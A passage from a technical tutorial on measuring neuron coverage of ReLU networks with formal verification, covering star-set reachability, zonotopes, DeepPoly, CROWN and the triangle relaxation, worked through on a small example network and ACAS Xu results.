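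These results show that NC-some lies between 92.2% and 96.0% over all the networks, if we ignore outputs between 0 and 0.01. The random tests had already reached 92.1%, so further testing could have raised coverage by at most four percentage points.

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, also looked for neurons that are always on. Over the full range of inputs, they proved that 4% of neurons were always off and 0.2% always on, so NC-some is about 96% and NC-every about 0.2%. They then divided each input's range into eight equal parts, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes. In a random sample of 50 boxes, an average of 70.2% of neurons were fixed in one state, and about a fifth of those were on, so NC-some is about 45% and NC-every about 15% in these boxes.

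Each pre-activation varies less in small boxes, so fewer cross zero and the gap between the readings is narrower. The solver left a few neurons undecided, so the true NC-some may be up to about three points lower.

### Other criteria as questions about ranges

A ReLU network is continuous, meaning its outputs never jump as the input changes gradually. If X is also connected (all in one piece), a neuron that outputs 0.25 on one input and 1.25 on another must take every value in between. Its outputs therefore form an interval, whose two ends determine three of the criteria that Ma and colleagues defined. KMNC counts the sections of the training range that the interval touches. SNAC depends on whether the largest output exceeds high(n), and NBC also depends on whether the smallest is below low(n).

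Using the training ranges given earlier, n1, n2 and n3 each have five sections between 0 and 1. In the small box, n1 and n2 output 0.25 to 1.25 and touch four sections each, while n3 outputs 0 to 0.5 and touches three. KMNC is therefore 11/15, compared with 15/15 for the full square. This shows that a box can reach full neuron coverage without reaching full coverage under a finer criterion.

The interval rule fails if X is in several pieces. The original suite, (0, 1) and (0, −1), consists of two separate points. Each of n1, n2 and n3 has a smallest output of 0 and a largest output of 1, so the rule would give a KMNC of 15/15. The true figure is 6/15 because no test produces the values in between. If X is made of several separate boxes, a tool has to find the sections covered by each box and then combine them.

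Top-k coverage requires comparisons between neurons. In the part of the small box where x2 is at least 0.05, n1 outputs 0.55 to 1.25 and n2 outputs 0.25 to 0.95. These intervals overlap, so they don't show whether n2 can ever be more active than n1. But the difference n1 − n2 = 2·x2 is always at least 0.1, so n1 is always more active. Similarly, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), sometimes recorded the differences between adjacent neurons because the separate ranges were often too loose for their safety proofs.

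In a layer with more than two neurons, even the differences between pairs may not be enough to determine top-k coverage. Suppose one neuron always outputs 0.4 and two others output x and 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. The first neuron's output exceeds the second's when x is below 0.4 and the third's when x is above 0.6, but it never exceeds both at once. Top-k coverage requires X to contain a single input on which fewer than k neurons in the layer have a higher output than the one in question. Combinatorial and path coverage likewise require a single input that produces a whole combination of on and off states.

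Sign-sign coverage concerns two inputs, so the analysis needs two copies of the network with the same weights. It checks whether X contains inputs x and x′ such that a and b both switch between the copies while the other neurons in a's layer do not. In the small box, no pair can be covered because n1 and n2 never switch. In the full square, two of the six pairs can be covered: (n2, n3), which the previous section covered, and (n1, n3), which the inputs (0, 1) and (−1, 0) cover.

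| Criterion, "some input" reading | Small box | Full square |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| KMNC, k = 5 | 11/15 | 15/15 |
| NBC | 2/10 | 3/10 |
| SNAC | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| TKNC, k = 1, ties to the lowest number | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Sign-sign | 0/6 | 2/6 |
| Combinatorial, groups of 2 | 6/16 | 9/16 |

NLC is not defined for a set alone, because the formula by Yuan and colleagues averages over inputs, which requires a probability distribution over X. If every point in the small box is equally likely, NLC is about 0.024. If (1, 0.25) and (0.5, −0.25) each occur half the time, it is about 0.069. If only one input occurs, it is 0.

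### Star sets and the volume of the input set

Yu's Vanderbilt University thesis, *Combining Reachable Set Computation with Neuron Coverage* (2020), extended the definition of neuron coverage from individual inputs to continuous sets such as star sets. A star set is defined by a centre, a list of direction vectors and linear constraints on the vectors' coefficients. According to VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, part of the documentation for the verification tool NNV, star sets can represent any bounded convex polytope, a flat-sided region without dents or holes. Yu also proposed a method for computing the volume of a star input set, as a rough measure of how much of the input space it occupies. Yu implemented both techniques in NNV and tested them on examples including ACAS Xu.

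When a star set has as many independent directions as there are inputs, a standard formula gives its volume:

volume = |det V| × (volume of the set of permitted coefficients)

where V is the matrix whose columns are the directions and det V is its determinant. The small box has centre (0.75, 0), directions (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25), and coefficients between −1 and 1. The determinant is 0.0625 and the coefficients fill a square of area 4, so the area of the box is 0.25.

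A larger input set can cover fewer neurons than a smaller one. The single input (0.75, 0.1) has no area, but it activates n1, n2 and n3, reaching the maximum coverage of 3/5. The box with x1 between −1 and −0.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5 has twice the area of the small box, but no input in it activates any neuron.

Volume is also hard to interpret when there are many inputs. Each of Lahav and Katz's boxes spans an eighth of every input's range but fills 0.003% of the total volume. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a box that spans half of every pixel's range fills about one part in 10²³⁶.

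### Choosing the input set

Whether a neuron can be covered depends on the choice of X. If x1 and x2 may range from −2 to 2, the input (1.5, 0) turns on n4 and (1.7, 0) turns on n5 as well. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* that if the previous layer could take any values, any neuron with a nonzero weight would be on for some of them and off for others. Such a neuron can be fixed in one state only because valid inputs never produce all of those values.

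Engineers can often specify valid inputs for a network that takes a few physical quantities, such as an aircraft's position and heading, by giving a range for each. Valid images are much harder to specify. Letting every pixel vary independently between 0 and 1 gives a box in which a typical image looks like television static. Cheng and colleagues report that verification over such a box always produced counterexamples, such as images without textures, that experts rejected because they were too unlike real camera images.

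If X is too large, some conclusions still hold for real images. A neuron that no image in the pixel box activates is never activated by a real image, and a neuron that every image in the box activates is activated by every real image. But a coverable neuron may respond only to static, so the NC-some target can be impossible for a realistic test suite to reach. If X is too small, the neurons found to be coverable really are, but a neuron that no image in X activates may still respond to a real image that X omits.

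Serra and colleagues tried to narrow the box for handwritten digits by requiring the sum of the 784 pixels to lie between 15 and 320, the range they had observed. They preferred this to limits on individual pixels, which would no longer fit if a digit moved or rotated. The constraint removes almost all of the box's volume, because the pixels of a random image sum to about 392 with little variation, but most of the images that remain are still random noise, only slightly darker.

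Another option is to start from a layer inside the network. Cheng and colleagues ran training images through a driving network developed by Audi and enclosed the outputs of a late layer in a polytope, which became the input set for the layers after it. Real inputs may produce outputs outside the polytope, so their proofs hold only while a monitor confirms that the layer's outputs stay inside it during operation. This approach gives no coverage information about neurons in earlier layers. It also rules out covering SNAC items in the starting layer, because the polytope excludes outputs above the training maximum.

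*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method yet exists for mathematically describing the range of real images a system might encounter, and that one current approach replaces the camera with a generative model.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using runway images of 8 × 16 pixels. A generator trained on 10,000 simulated images turns four numbers into an image. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and the other two capture other variation, such as how much of the dashed centreline is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with 4 inputs instead of 128, and X becomes a box again.

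The guarantees then apply only to images that the generator can produce. To check how much the generator misses, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. One of their generators closely matched the real images, but another showed signs of mode collapse, meaning that it produced too little variety. An analysis using such a generator could classify a neuron as uncoverable even though an ordinary runway image activates it.

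## Exact propagation with star sets

Given an input set X, a computer can compute exactly which neurons of a ReLU network the inputs in X can cover. It splits X into pieces on which the network is linear and propagates them layer by layer. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do this with star sets.

### Star sets and linear layers

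With centre c, basis vectors v1 to vm (the directions of the previous section) and linear constraints P on the coefficients α1 to αm, a star set contains the points

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, for all coefficients that satisfy P

If the basis vectors are the columns of a matrix V, this is x = c + Vα. For the full square in the example, the centre is (0, 0), the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and P requires both coefficients to lie between −1 and 1. The coefficients are then the inputs, with α1 = x1 and α2 = x2.

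Applying a layer's weight matrix W and biases b to a star gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α

The affine map Wx + b turns the star into another star, with centre Wc + b and basis matrix WV. The constraints stay the same because the map moves the points without changing which coefficients satisfy P. In layer 1 of the example, the basis vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the pre-activations are u1 = α1 + α2 and u2 = α1 − α2.

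Each pre-activation is a linear function of the coefficients, so finding its largest value over the star is a linear program (LP):

maximise (entry i of c) + (row i of V)·α, subject to P

A second LP finds the smallest value. The two values are the exact ends of the neuron's range over the star, because every permitted α gives a point in the star. For u1, they are −2 and 2.

Later layers do not add coefficients, so each LP for an ACAS Xu network has 5 variables, one for each input, even though each hidden layer has 50 neurons. The number of constraints grows by at most one for each neuron.

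### The ReLU step

After the linear part, the algorithm applies ReLU to one neuron at a time. What happens to the star depends on the neuron's range:

- If the smallest value is zero or more, ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is.
- If the largest value is zero or less, ReLU always outputs zero. The algorithm sets the neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
- If the range crosses zero, the algorithm splits the star in two. One part gets the extra constraint that the pre-activation is at least zero, and is otherwise unchanged. The other gets the constraint that the pre-activation is at most zero, and the algorithm sets the neuron's entry to zero there.

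The new constraints are also linear in α, so both parts are stars. They overlap where the pre-activation is exactly zero, but this doesn't affect the result because both branches of ReLU output zero there.

In the example, u1 ranges from −2 to 2, so the square splits along the line α1 + α2 = 0. In the part where n1 is off, the basis vectors change from (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The coefficients still identify the input each point came from, even though n1 no longer depends on them.

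### The algorithm with a coverage check

For a threshold t of zero or more, a ReLU neuron's output is above t exactly when its pre-activation is above t. The LPs that determine whether to split a star therefore also determine whether the star covers the neuron. Step 4 below adds this check to the procedure by Tran and colleagues.

1. Write X as a star and mark every neuron as not covered.
2. Take a star that enters the current layer. Replace c with Wc + b and V with WV.
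3. For each neuron in the layer, solve two LPs to find its smallest and largest pre-activation over the star.
4. If a neuron's largest pre-activation is above t, mark the neuron as covered.
5. Apply the ReLU step to each neuron in turn, on the star and on any parts that earlier splits have produced.
6. Discard any part whose constraints have no solution, which an LP can check.
7. Once every star entering the layer has gone through steps 2 to 6, pass the resulting stars to the next layer and return to step 2.
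8. After the last hidden layer, report every unmarked neuron as uncoverable.

The result is exact because no step loses reachable points or adds unreachable ones. The parts of a split star together contain all its points, so every neuron that some input in X activates is marked. Every point of every star also comes from some input in X, so every marked neuron can be covered.

The same run can find the neurons that are always covered, those whose smallest pre-activation is above t in every star. If only coverage matters, the algorithm can skip the splits in the last hidden layer, since no later hidden neuron depends on them. It can also stop early if it has marked every neuron. It can't do so if even one neuron is uncoverable, because proving that no input activates that neuron requires checking every star that enters its layer.

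### Why n4 and n5 are uncoverable

In the example, both neurons in layer 1 cross zero. The first split cuts the square along one diagonal, and the second cuts each half along the other diagonal. This leaves four stars, one for each triangle.

| Triangle of inputs | n1 | n2 | Pre-activation of n3 | Largest for n4 | Largest for n5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | −2 to 2 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
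| Upper | x1 + x2 | 0 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Lower | 0 | x1 − x2 | −2 to 0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −3.2 |

The sum n1 + n2 is 2·x1 in the right triangle, x1 + x2 in the upper one, x1 − x2 in the lower one and 0 in the left one. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the sum never exceeds 2. The pre-activation is therefore at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 for n4 and 2 − 3.2 = −1.2 for n5, so no input in the square can activate either neuron.

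The two original tests, (0, 1) and (0, −1), therefore covered all three coverable neurons. Their neuron coverage of 3/5 was the highest that any set of tests from the square could reach.

In layer 2, only n3 crosses zero, and only in the right triangle. This splits the triangle along the line x2 = 0, so the full algorithm ends with five stars. Each star has its own activation pattern, so only five of the 32 conceivable patterns occur on the square. The two original tests lie in the upper and lower triangles, so they cover every coverable neuron but produce only two of the five patterns. They miss, for example, the pattern in the upper half of the right triangle, where n1, n2 and n3 are all on.

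### From a star back to a test

When an LP finds a neuron's largest pre-activation, it also finds coefficients α that produce it. If c0 and V0 are the centre and basis matrix of the original input set, the corresponding input is

x = c0 + V0·α

This input lies in X and activates the neuron, so we can add it to the test suite. In the upper triangle, the largest pre-activation of n3 is 2, at α = (1, 1). The input (1, 1) indeed gives n1 = 2, n2 = 0 and n3 = 2. Another LP gives (1, −1) for n2, and these two inputs cover every coverable neuron.

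We can also use the stars to find all the inputs that activate a neuron. For each star entering the neuron's layer, we keep the coefficients for which the pre-activation is above t and map them back to inputs. For n3, this gives the part of the square where x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive. Its area is 1.5 out of 4, so a uniformly random test activates n3 with a probability of 37.5%. If this share were very small, random testing would probably miss the neuron even though some input covers it.

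Tran and colleagues applied this idea to safety properties. On one ACAS Xu network, the outputs of 60 out of 421 stars reached the unsafe region. Tracing them back to the complete set of inputs that violate the property took about a second.

### Running in parallel and solving fewer LPs

Each star can be processed independently, so a computer can work on several at once on separate cores. Tran and colleagues divide the stars entering each layer among the cores, then collect the results for the next layer. For coverage, the cores only need to combine their lists of marked neurons at the end. On one ACAS Xu problem, using ten cores instead of one cut the time from 790 seconds to 80.

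Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for ways to solve fewer LPs. The ReLU step only requires checking whether a neuron's range crosses zero, and a faster calculation can often do that.

One of their methods stores a known point with each star. Suppose the right triangle's stored point is the input (1, 0.5), which gives n3 a pre-activation of 1. The range then reaches above zero, so one LP for the smallest value is enough to decide whether to split. With a threshold of zero, the stored point also proves that n3 is coverable.

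Another method uses a zonotope, which is like a star except that each coefficient can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the others are. Finding the largest value of a pre-activation over a zonotope takes only a sum:

largest value = (entry i of c) + (sum of the absolute values in row i of V)

Bak and colleagues keep a zonotope alongside each star. The zonotope goes through the same linear maps as the star but ignores the constraints that splits add, so it always contains the star. If the whole zonotope is on one side of zero for a neuron, so is the star, and no LP is necessary for that neuron.

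In the right triangle of the example, the pre-activation of n4 is 2·α1 − 2.5. The zonotope gives an upper bound of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the pre-activation is always negative and no LP is needed. In the upper triangle, the pre-activation of n3 is α1 + α2. The zonotope gives a range of −2 to 2 because it ignores the constraint that α1 + α2 is at least zero, so an LP is needed to find the true range of 0 to 2. Layer 2 requires 12 such checks, one for each pair of its four stars and three neurons, and nine of them need only the zonotope bounds.

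A coverage tool must also compare these ranges with the threshold t. If the largest value over the zonotope is t or less, the star doesn't cover the neuron. If it is greater than t, the star may or may not cover the neuron, because the point that produces this value may lie outside the star.

The zonotope fits the star less closely as splits accumulate, so Bak and colleagues shrink it after each split by narrowing the interval for each coefficient. They compared an LP-based method for doing this with a quicker geometric rule that uses only the newest constraint. In the right triangle, only the LP-based method would help, because showing that α1 is at least 0 requires both constraints. But the quicker rule gave better running times overall on the ACAS Xu networks.

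Bak and colleagues tested these changes on 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Their program solved about 120 before they added the stored points and zonotopes, and about 145 afterwards. They were verifying safety properties, where a program can stop as soon as it finds a violation, so the gains for coverage could differ.

### Polyhedron methods and the NNV tool

Researchers split sets at zero before they used stars to do it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ExactReach, which propagates unions of polytopes through a ReLU network. Tran, Musau and colleagues ran a similar procedure on several cores in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2019).

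These programs described a polytope by its flat sides. To apply a layer's weights, such a program typically converts the sides into a list of corners, multiplies every corner by the weights and converts the result back. The conversions are slow in high dimensions. For example, a box in 50 dimensions has 100 sides but about 10¹⁵ corners. A star avoids these conversions because applying the weights changes only c and V. On ACAS Xu problems, the star method was on average more than 70 times faster.

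The polyhedron method's one advantage was that it deleted any polytope that lay inside the other half of the same split. After layer 1 of the example, the pairs (n1, n2) from the right triangle of inputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The other three stars give only two edges and a corner of that triangle. The polyhedron method would therefore keep one polytope where the star method keeps four stars. The ranges in layer 2 would be the same, but deleting the polytopes would also delete the record of which inputs produce which activation patterns.

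Tran and colleagues built the star method into NNV, the tool in which Yu later implemented coverage for star sets. The latest version, described in *NNV3* (2026), still offers the exact method and adds variants of star sets for video, graph neural networks and networks whose weights may vary. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the NNV team chooses between exact and approximate analysis based on the size of the network and its input.

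Exact analysis is not the default. VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, part of the tool's documentation, recommends it for small networks and critical applications, because the number of stars can grow exponentially. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, also describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks.

### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

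The proof that the algorithm is exact assumes real-number arithmetic. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Rounding affects both the analysis and the network. LP solvers usually work in floating point and accept a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a small tolerance. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't account for rounding, mostly because they lacked a fast LP solver that rounds its bounds outwards to keep them valid. They add that NNV and several other tools also rely on numerical LP solvers. VeriVITAL states that a property "provably holds" when exact analysis reports it as safe. This is true of the mathematical algorithm,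 but rounding errors could make it false for the running program.

The network itself may also compute slightly different outputs on different hardware or software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that a verifier can be sound in theory, meaning that whatever it proves is true, without being sound for the deployed network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had ruled this out. That verifier used mixed-integer programming instead of star sets, but it too relied on a floating-point solver.

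They deliberately searched for inputs where the error would matter, so their results don't show how often it matters by accident. For coverage, whether it matters depends on how close a neuron's largest pre-activation is to the threshold. The maximum for n4 is −0.5, and any rounding error in such a small network would be far smaller than 0.5. If the bias of n4 were −2 instead of −2.5, the maximum would be exactly 0, and an error of one billionth could make the solver report an uncoverable neuron as coverable.

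Testers can check a claim that a neuron is coverable by running the input from the LP through the deployed network, but no single run can confirm that a neuron is uncoverable. If the solver wrongly reports that a star is empty, the algorithm discards all the inputs in it, and a neuron that only those inputs activate will look uncoverable.

A cautious tool could call a neuron uncoverable only if its maximum is below the threshold by some margin, and leave closer cases undecided. The margin would have to come from a proven bound on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard argue that ad hoc adjustments can't restore the guarantee, and that a verifier should model the floating-point calculations correctly or conservatively. They also suggest using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

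### Other activation functions and unbounded inputs

The splitting method also works for other activation functions made of straight pieces. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, give exact steps for several of them:

- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant γ instead of replacing them with zero. The star splits in two as before, and the algorithm multiplies the neuron's entries by γ in the negative part.
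- Hard tanh leaves values between a lower and an upper limit unchanged and replaces values outside the limits with the nearest limit. A star can split into three parts.
- A function with k straight pieces can split a star into as many as k parts, each with its own linear map.

The coverage check still compares a neuron's largest output with the threshold. A ReLU neuron that is uncoverable at a threshold of 0 always outputs zero and has no effect on later layers, but a leaky ReLU neuron that is uncoverable at the same threshold can pass negative numbers to them.

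Antal and colleagues also allow unbounded input sets. The exact steps stay the same, but the LP that maximizes a pre-activation may now have no finite maximum. With ReLU, the neuron is then coverable at any threshold. If x1 had no upper limit in the example, n1 + n2 could grow without limit, and both n4 and n5 would be coverable.

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh bend flat-sided sets into curved ones. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations α and 2α, their sigmoid outputs trace a curve as α varies, and no finite collection of stars matches that curve exactly. *NNV* therefore offers exact analysis for ReLU and for a function that clips values at two limits, but only approximate analysis for the sigmoid and tanh. Antal and colleagues note that the reachability problem for such functions is undecidable in most cases.

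The first hidden layer is an exception because its pre-activations are still linear functions of the input, so LPs give their exact ranges. The sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so the largest output is the function's value at the largest pre-activation. From the second hidden layer onwards, the incoming set is generally curved, so a star can only enclose it.

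## Approximate propagation with guaranteed bounds

The exact method can split a star into exponentially many pieces. An approximate method keeps one simple set for each layer instead. This set is an over-approximation, which means it contains every value the layer can take and may contain some it cannot. The range it gives for a neuron's pre-activation can therefore be too wide but never too narrow.

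As in the exact method, a pre-activation range that lies on one side of zero needs no special treatment. If a pre-activation p has a range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the graph of the neuron's output v = ReLU(p) bends at zero, and an approximate method encloses the graph in a single shape. Approximate methods differ mainly in the shape they use.

### Intervals

The simplest method stores only a smallest and a largest value for each neuron. Its rule for ReLU is

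0 ≤ v ≤ u

Interval arithmetic computes an upper bound on a neuron's pre-activation by multiplying each positive weight by the largest value of the incoming neuron and each negative weight by the smallest, then adding the products and the bias.

On the full square of the example, n1 and n2 each range from 0 to 2, so their sum is at most 4. The resulting upper bounds on the pre-activations are 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 for n4 and 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 for n5, while the exact maxima are −0.5 and −1.2.

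The error arises because intervals treat n1 and n2 as independent. In fact n1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where n2 is 0, and n2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where n1 is 0.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep some of the connection between neurons, because different neurons can share the same coefficients. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), introduced a ReLU rule for zonotopes in a tool called DeepZ:

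v = λ·p + μ + μ·ε, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)) and −1 ≤ ε ≤ 1

Here ε is a new coefficient that stands for the unknown error. The rule encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. Singh and colleagues proved that this slope minimizes the parallelogram's area.

In the example, both ranges in layer 1 are [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 0.5:

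n1 = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε1

n2 = 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε2

When we add these, x2 cancels and leaves n1 + n2 = x1 + 1 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2, which is at most 3. The upper bounds fall to 0.5 for n4 and −0.2 for n5. But the lower bounds get worse because the parallelogram extends below zero, which allows negative outputs that ReLU never produces. The lower bound for n4 is −3.5, while intervals give −2.5. A tool can run both methods and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds.

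DeepZ also handles the sigmoid and tanh, for which no exact method with stars exists beyond the first hidden layer. It bounds the curve between l and u with two parallel lines, one through each endpoint, whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at those endpoints. DeepZ rounds all its calculations outwards, so rounding errors in the analysis cannot make a bound too tight.

### Linear bounds

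DeepPoly, a tool that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, presented a year later, bounds each output by one line from below and one from above:

α·p ≤ v ≤ λ·(p − l), with λ = u/(u − l) as before

DeepPoly sets α to 0 if u ≤ −l and to 1 otherwise, because that choice encloses less area. Keeping both lower lines would enclose even less, but the number of constraints could then grow rapidly as the analysis moves through the layers.

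To bound a neuron, DeepPoly works backwards. It writes the pre-activation in terms of the previous layer and replaces each neuron there with its upper line if the weight is positive or its lower line if the weight is negative. It repeats this, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. This procedure is called back-substitution. For n4 it gives

n1 + n2 − 2.5 ≤ (0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1) + (0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1) − 2.5 = x1 − 0.5

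The last step is to maximise a linear function over the inputs. For a box in which every input lies within r of the centre, the maximum is the function's value at the centre plus r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here that is −0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.5, the same as the zonotope bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the formula for a more general family of regions. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) says that DeepPoly remains one of the most widely used tools of its kind.

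CROWN, a closely related method, uses the same upper line but lets the lower slope α vary, which can give tighter bounds. If x1 ranges only from 0.25 to 1 while x2 still ranges from −1 to 1, the pre-activations in layer 1 range from −0.75 to 2, so DeepPoly's area rule sets α to 1. This gives an upper bound of about 2.2 for n3, whereas α = 0 gives the exact bound, 2. Plain intervals also give 2, so linear bounds aren't always tighter than intervals. A later version called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound.

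*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) compares the methods on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. The output's true range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN with α = 0 gives bounds of −42 and 24.3, and interval propagation gives −56 and 32.

### The triangle relaxation and approximate stars

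The tightest convex shape around the graph of ReLU is a triangle, which keeps both lower lines:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ p and v ≤ λ·(p − l)

Tran and colleagues use this triangle in an approximate version of their star method. When a neuron's input range crosses zero, the algorithm adds one new coefficient for the neuron's output and the three constraints above instead of splitting the star, so each layer has a single star. A network with N neurons adds at most N coefficients and 3N constraints, and the algorithm solves LPs to find each neuron's range. The extra constraints don't multiply as they would in DeepPoly, because the LP handles them all together without substitution.

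The table compares the four rules. It gives the area of each rule's shape around the graph of ReLU when the input range is −2 to 2, as in layer 1 of the example.

| Method | Rule when l < 0 < u | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ v ≤ u | 8 |
| Zonotope | v = λ·p + μ + μ·ε | 4 |
| Linear bounds | α·p ≤ v ≤ λ·(p − l), DeepPoly's choice of α | 4 |
| Triangle | v ≥ 0, v ≥ p, v ≤ λ·(p − l) | 2 |

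A smaller area doesn't always improve the bound that matters. For n4 and n5, three of the methods give the same upper bounds:

| Method | Range for n4 | Range for n5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2.5 to 1.5 | −3.2 to 0.8 |
| Zonotope | −3.5 to 0.5 | −4.2 to −0.2 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | −2.5 to 0.5 | −3.2 to −0.2 |
| Triangle | −2.5 to 0.5 | −3.2 to −0.2 |
| Exact | −2.5 to −0.5 | −3.2 to −1.2 |

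The triangle therefore proves that no input in the square activates n5, and intervals don't. Neither settles n4.

The extra lower line in approximate stars helps on deeper networks. Tran and colleagues tried to prove 17 safety properties of ACAS Xu networks, all of which hold. The exact method proved all 17, approximate stars 14, DeepPoly's rule 6 and zonotopes 5. They reimplemented DeepPoly's rule and the zonotope method themselves for the comparison. On digit classifiers with several hidden layers, approximate stars guaranteed a correct label under larger disturbances than the other two approximate methods did. With a single hidden layer, all three gave identical results.

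NNV also offers relaxed stars, which save time by solving LPs for only some neurons and using quick estimates for the rest. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* explains that the relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact reachable set. With a relaxation of 0, NNV solves every LP, so the relaxed star is the same as the approximate star. In the example, a relaxed star that used intervals instead of solving the LP for n5 would give a bound of 0.8 and so fail to prove n5 uncoverable.

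### Three verdicts

An over-approximation gives a lower bound L and an upper bound U for a neuron's output, with

L ≤ true smallest output ≤ true largest output ≤ U

For a threshold t, this allows three verdicts:

- If U ≤ t, the true largest output is also t or less, so the neuron is uncoverable.
- If L > t, the true smallest output is also above t, so the neuron is always covered.
- Otherwise, the neuron is undecided.

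With a threshold of zero or more, the pre-activation bounds can replace the output bounds, as in the exact method. In the terminology of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, this method is sound but not complete, because it sometimes returns "unknown".

Verification papers use similar categories with a threshold of zero. Marzari and colleagues classify neurons as inactive, active or unstable according to their computed bounds, while Serra and colleagues call a neuron stably inactive or stably active if it is inactive or active for all valid inputs. Neuron n4, for example, is unstable in the first sense but stably inactive in the second.

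The number of undecided neurons depends on the input set. In the small box used earlier, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, intervals already prove that n1 and n2 are always covered and that n4 and n5 are uncoverable, leaving only n3 undecided. The other three methods make no error in this box, because neither pre-activation in layer 1 crosses zero.

### Lower and upper coverage figures

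A tool that counts undecided neurons as covered overstates NC-some, the share of neurons that some input in the set activates. On the full square, intervals would give a coverage of 5/5 and the triangle 4/5, although the true value is 3/5. A developer could therefore raise the reported coverage by switching from the triangle to the less precise intervals. Finer criteria have the same problem, because a range that is too wide overlaps output sections that no input reaches.

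Reporting two figures avoids this:

lower figure = (neurons proved coverable) / |N|

upper figure = (neurons not proved uncoverable) / |N|

The true NC-some always lies between these two values, and their difference is the share of undecided neurons. A neuron is coverable if a test activates it or if its lower bound is above the threshold. In the first hidden layer, an upper bound above the threshold is also enough, because the bounds there are exact when the input set is a box. In the range given earlier for the ACAS Xu networks, 92.2% is the lower value and 96.0% is the upper.

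| Method on the full square | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| Triangle | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Triangle and the two original tests | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Triangle on four quarters of the square, and the two tests | 3/5 | 3/5 |

NC-every is the share of neurons that every input activates. Its lower bound counts the neurons proved to be active for every input, and its upper bound counts those that have been active in every test so far.

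### Settling undecided neurons

The next step that takes the least computation is to search for an input that activates the neuron. The LP solution for an approximate star includes input values, which can be tried as a candidate. For n4, the LP's maximum of 0.5 occurs at the input (1, 0), among others, with n1 = n2 = 1.5. But running (1, 0) through the network gives n1 = n2 = 1 and a pre-activation of −0.5 for n4, so the LP solution exists only in the over-approximation.

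Other options are random sampling and gradient ascent on n4's pre-activation, the kind of search that DeepXplore uses. From (0.5, 0.2), gradient ascent increases x1 until it reaches the edge of the square at (1, 0.2), where n4's pre-activation is still −0.5. From (−0.5, 0), it can't move, because n1 and n2 are both off and small changes to the input don't affect layer 2. Both neurons are off in a quarter of the square, so a tool should try several starting points.

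If the search fails, a tool can try to tighten the bounds, for example by moving from intervals to the triangle relaxation. It can also split the input set and analyse each piece. A neuron is uncoverable if it is uncoverable in every piece, and coverable if it is coverable in any piece.

Halving the range of only one input of the square reduces the triangle's bound for n4 from 0.5 to about 0.17. Halving both gives four quarters. In the quarter where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the pre-activation of n1 is never negative, so only n2 needs approximation, and

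n1 + n2 ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2 + 1) = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

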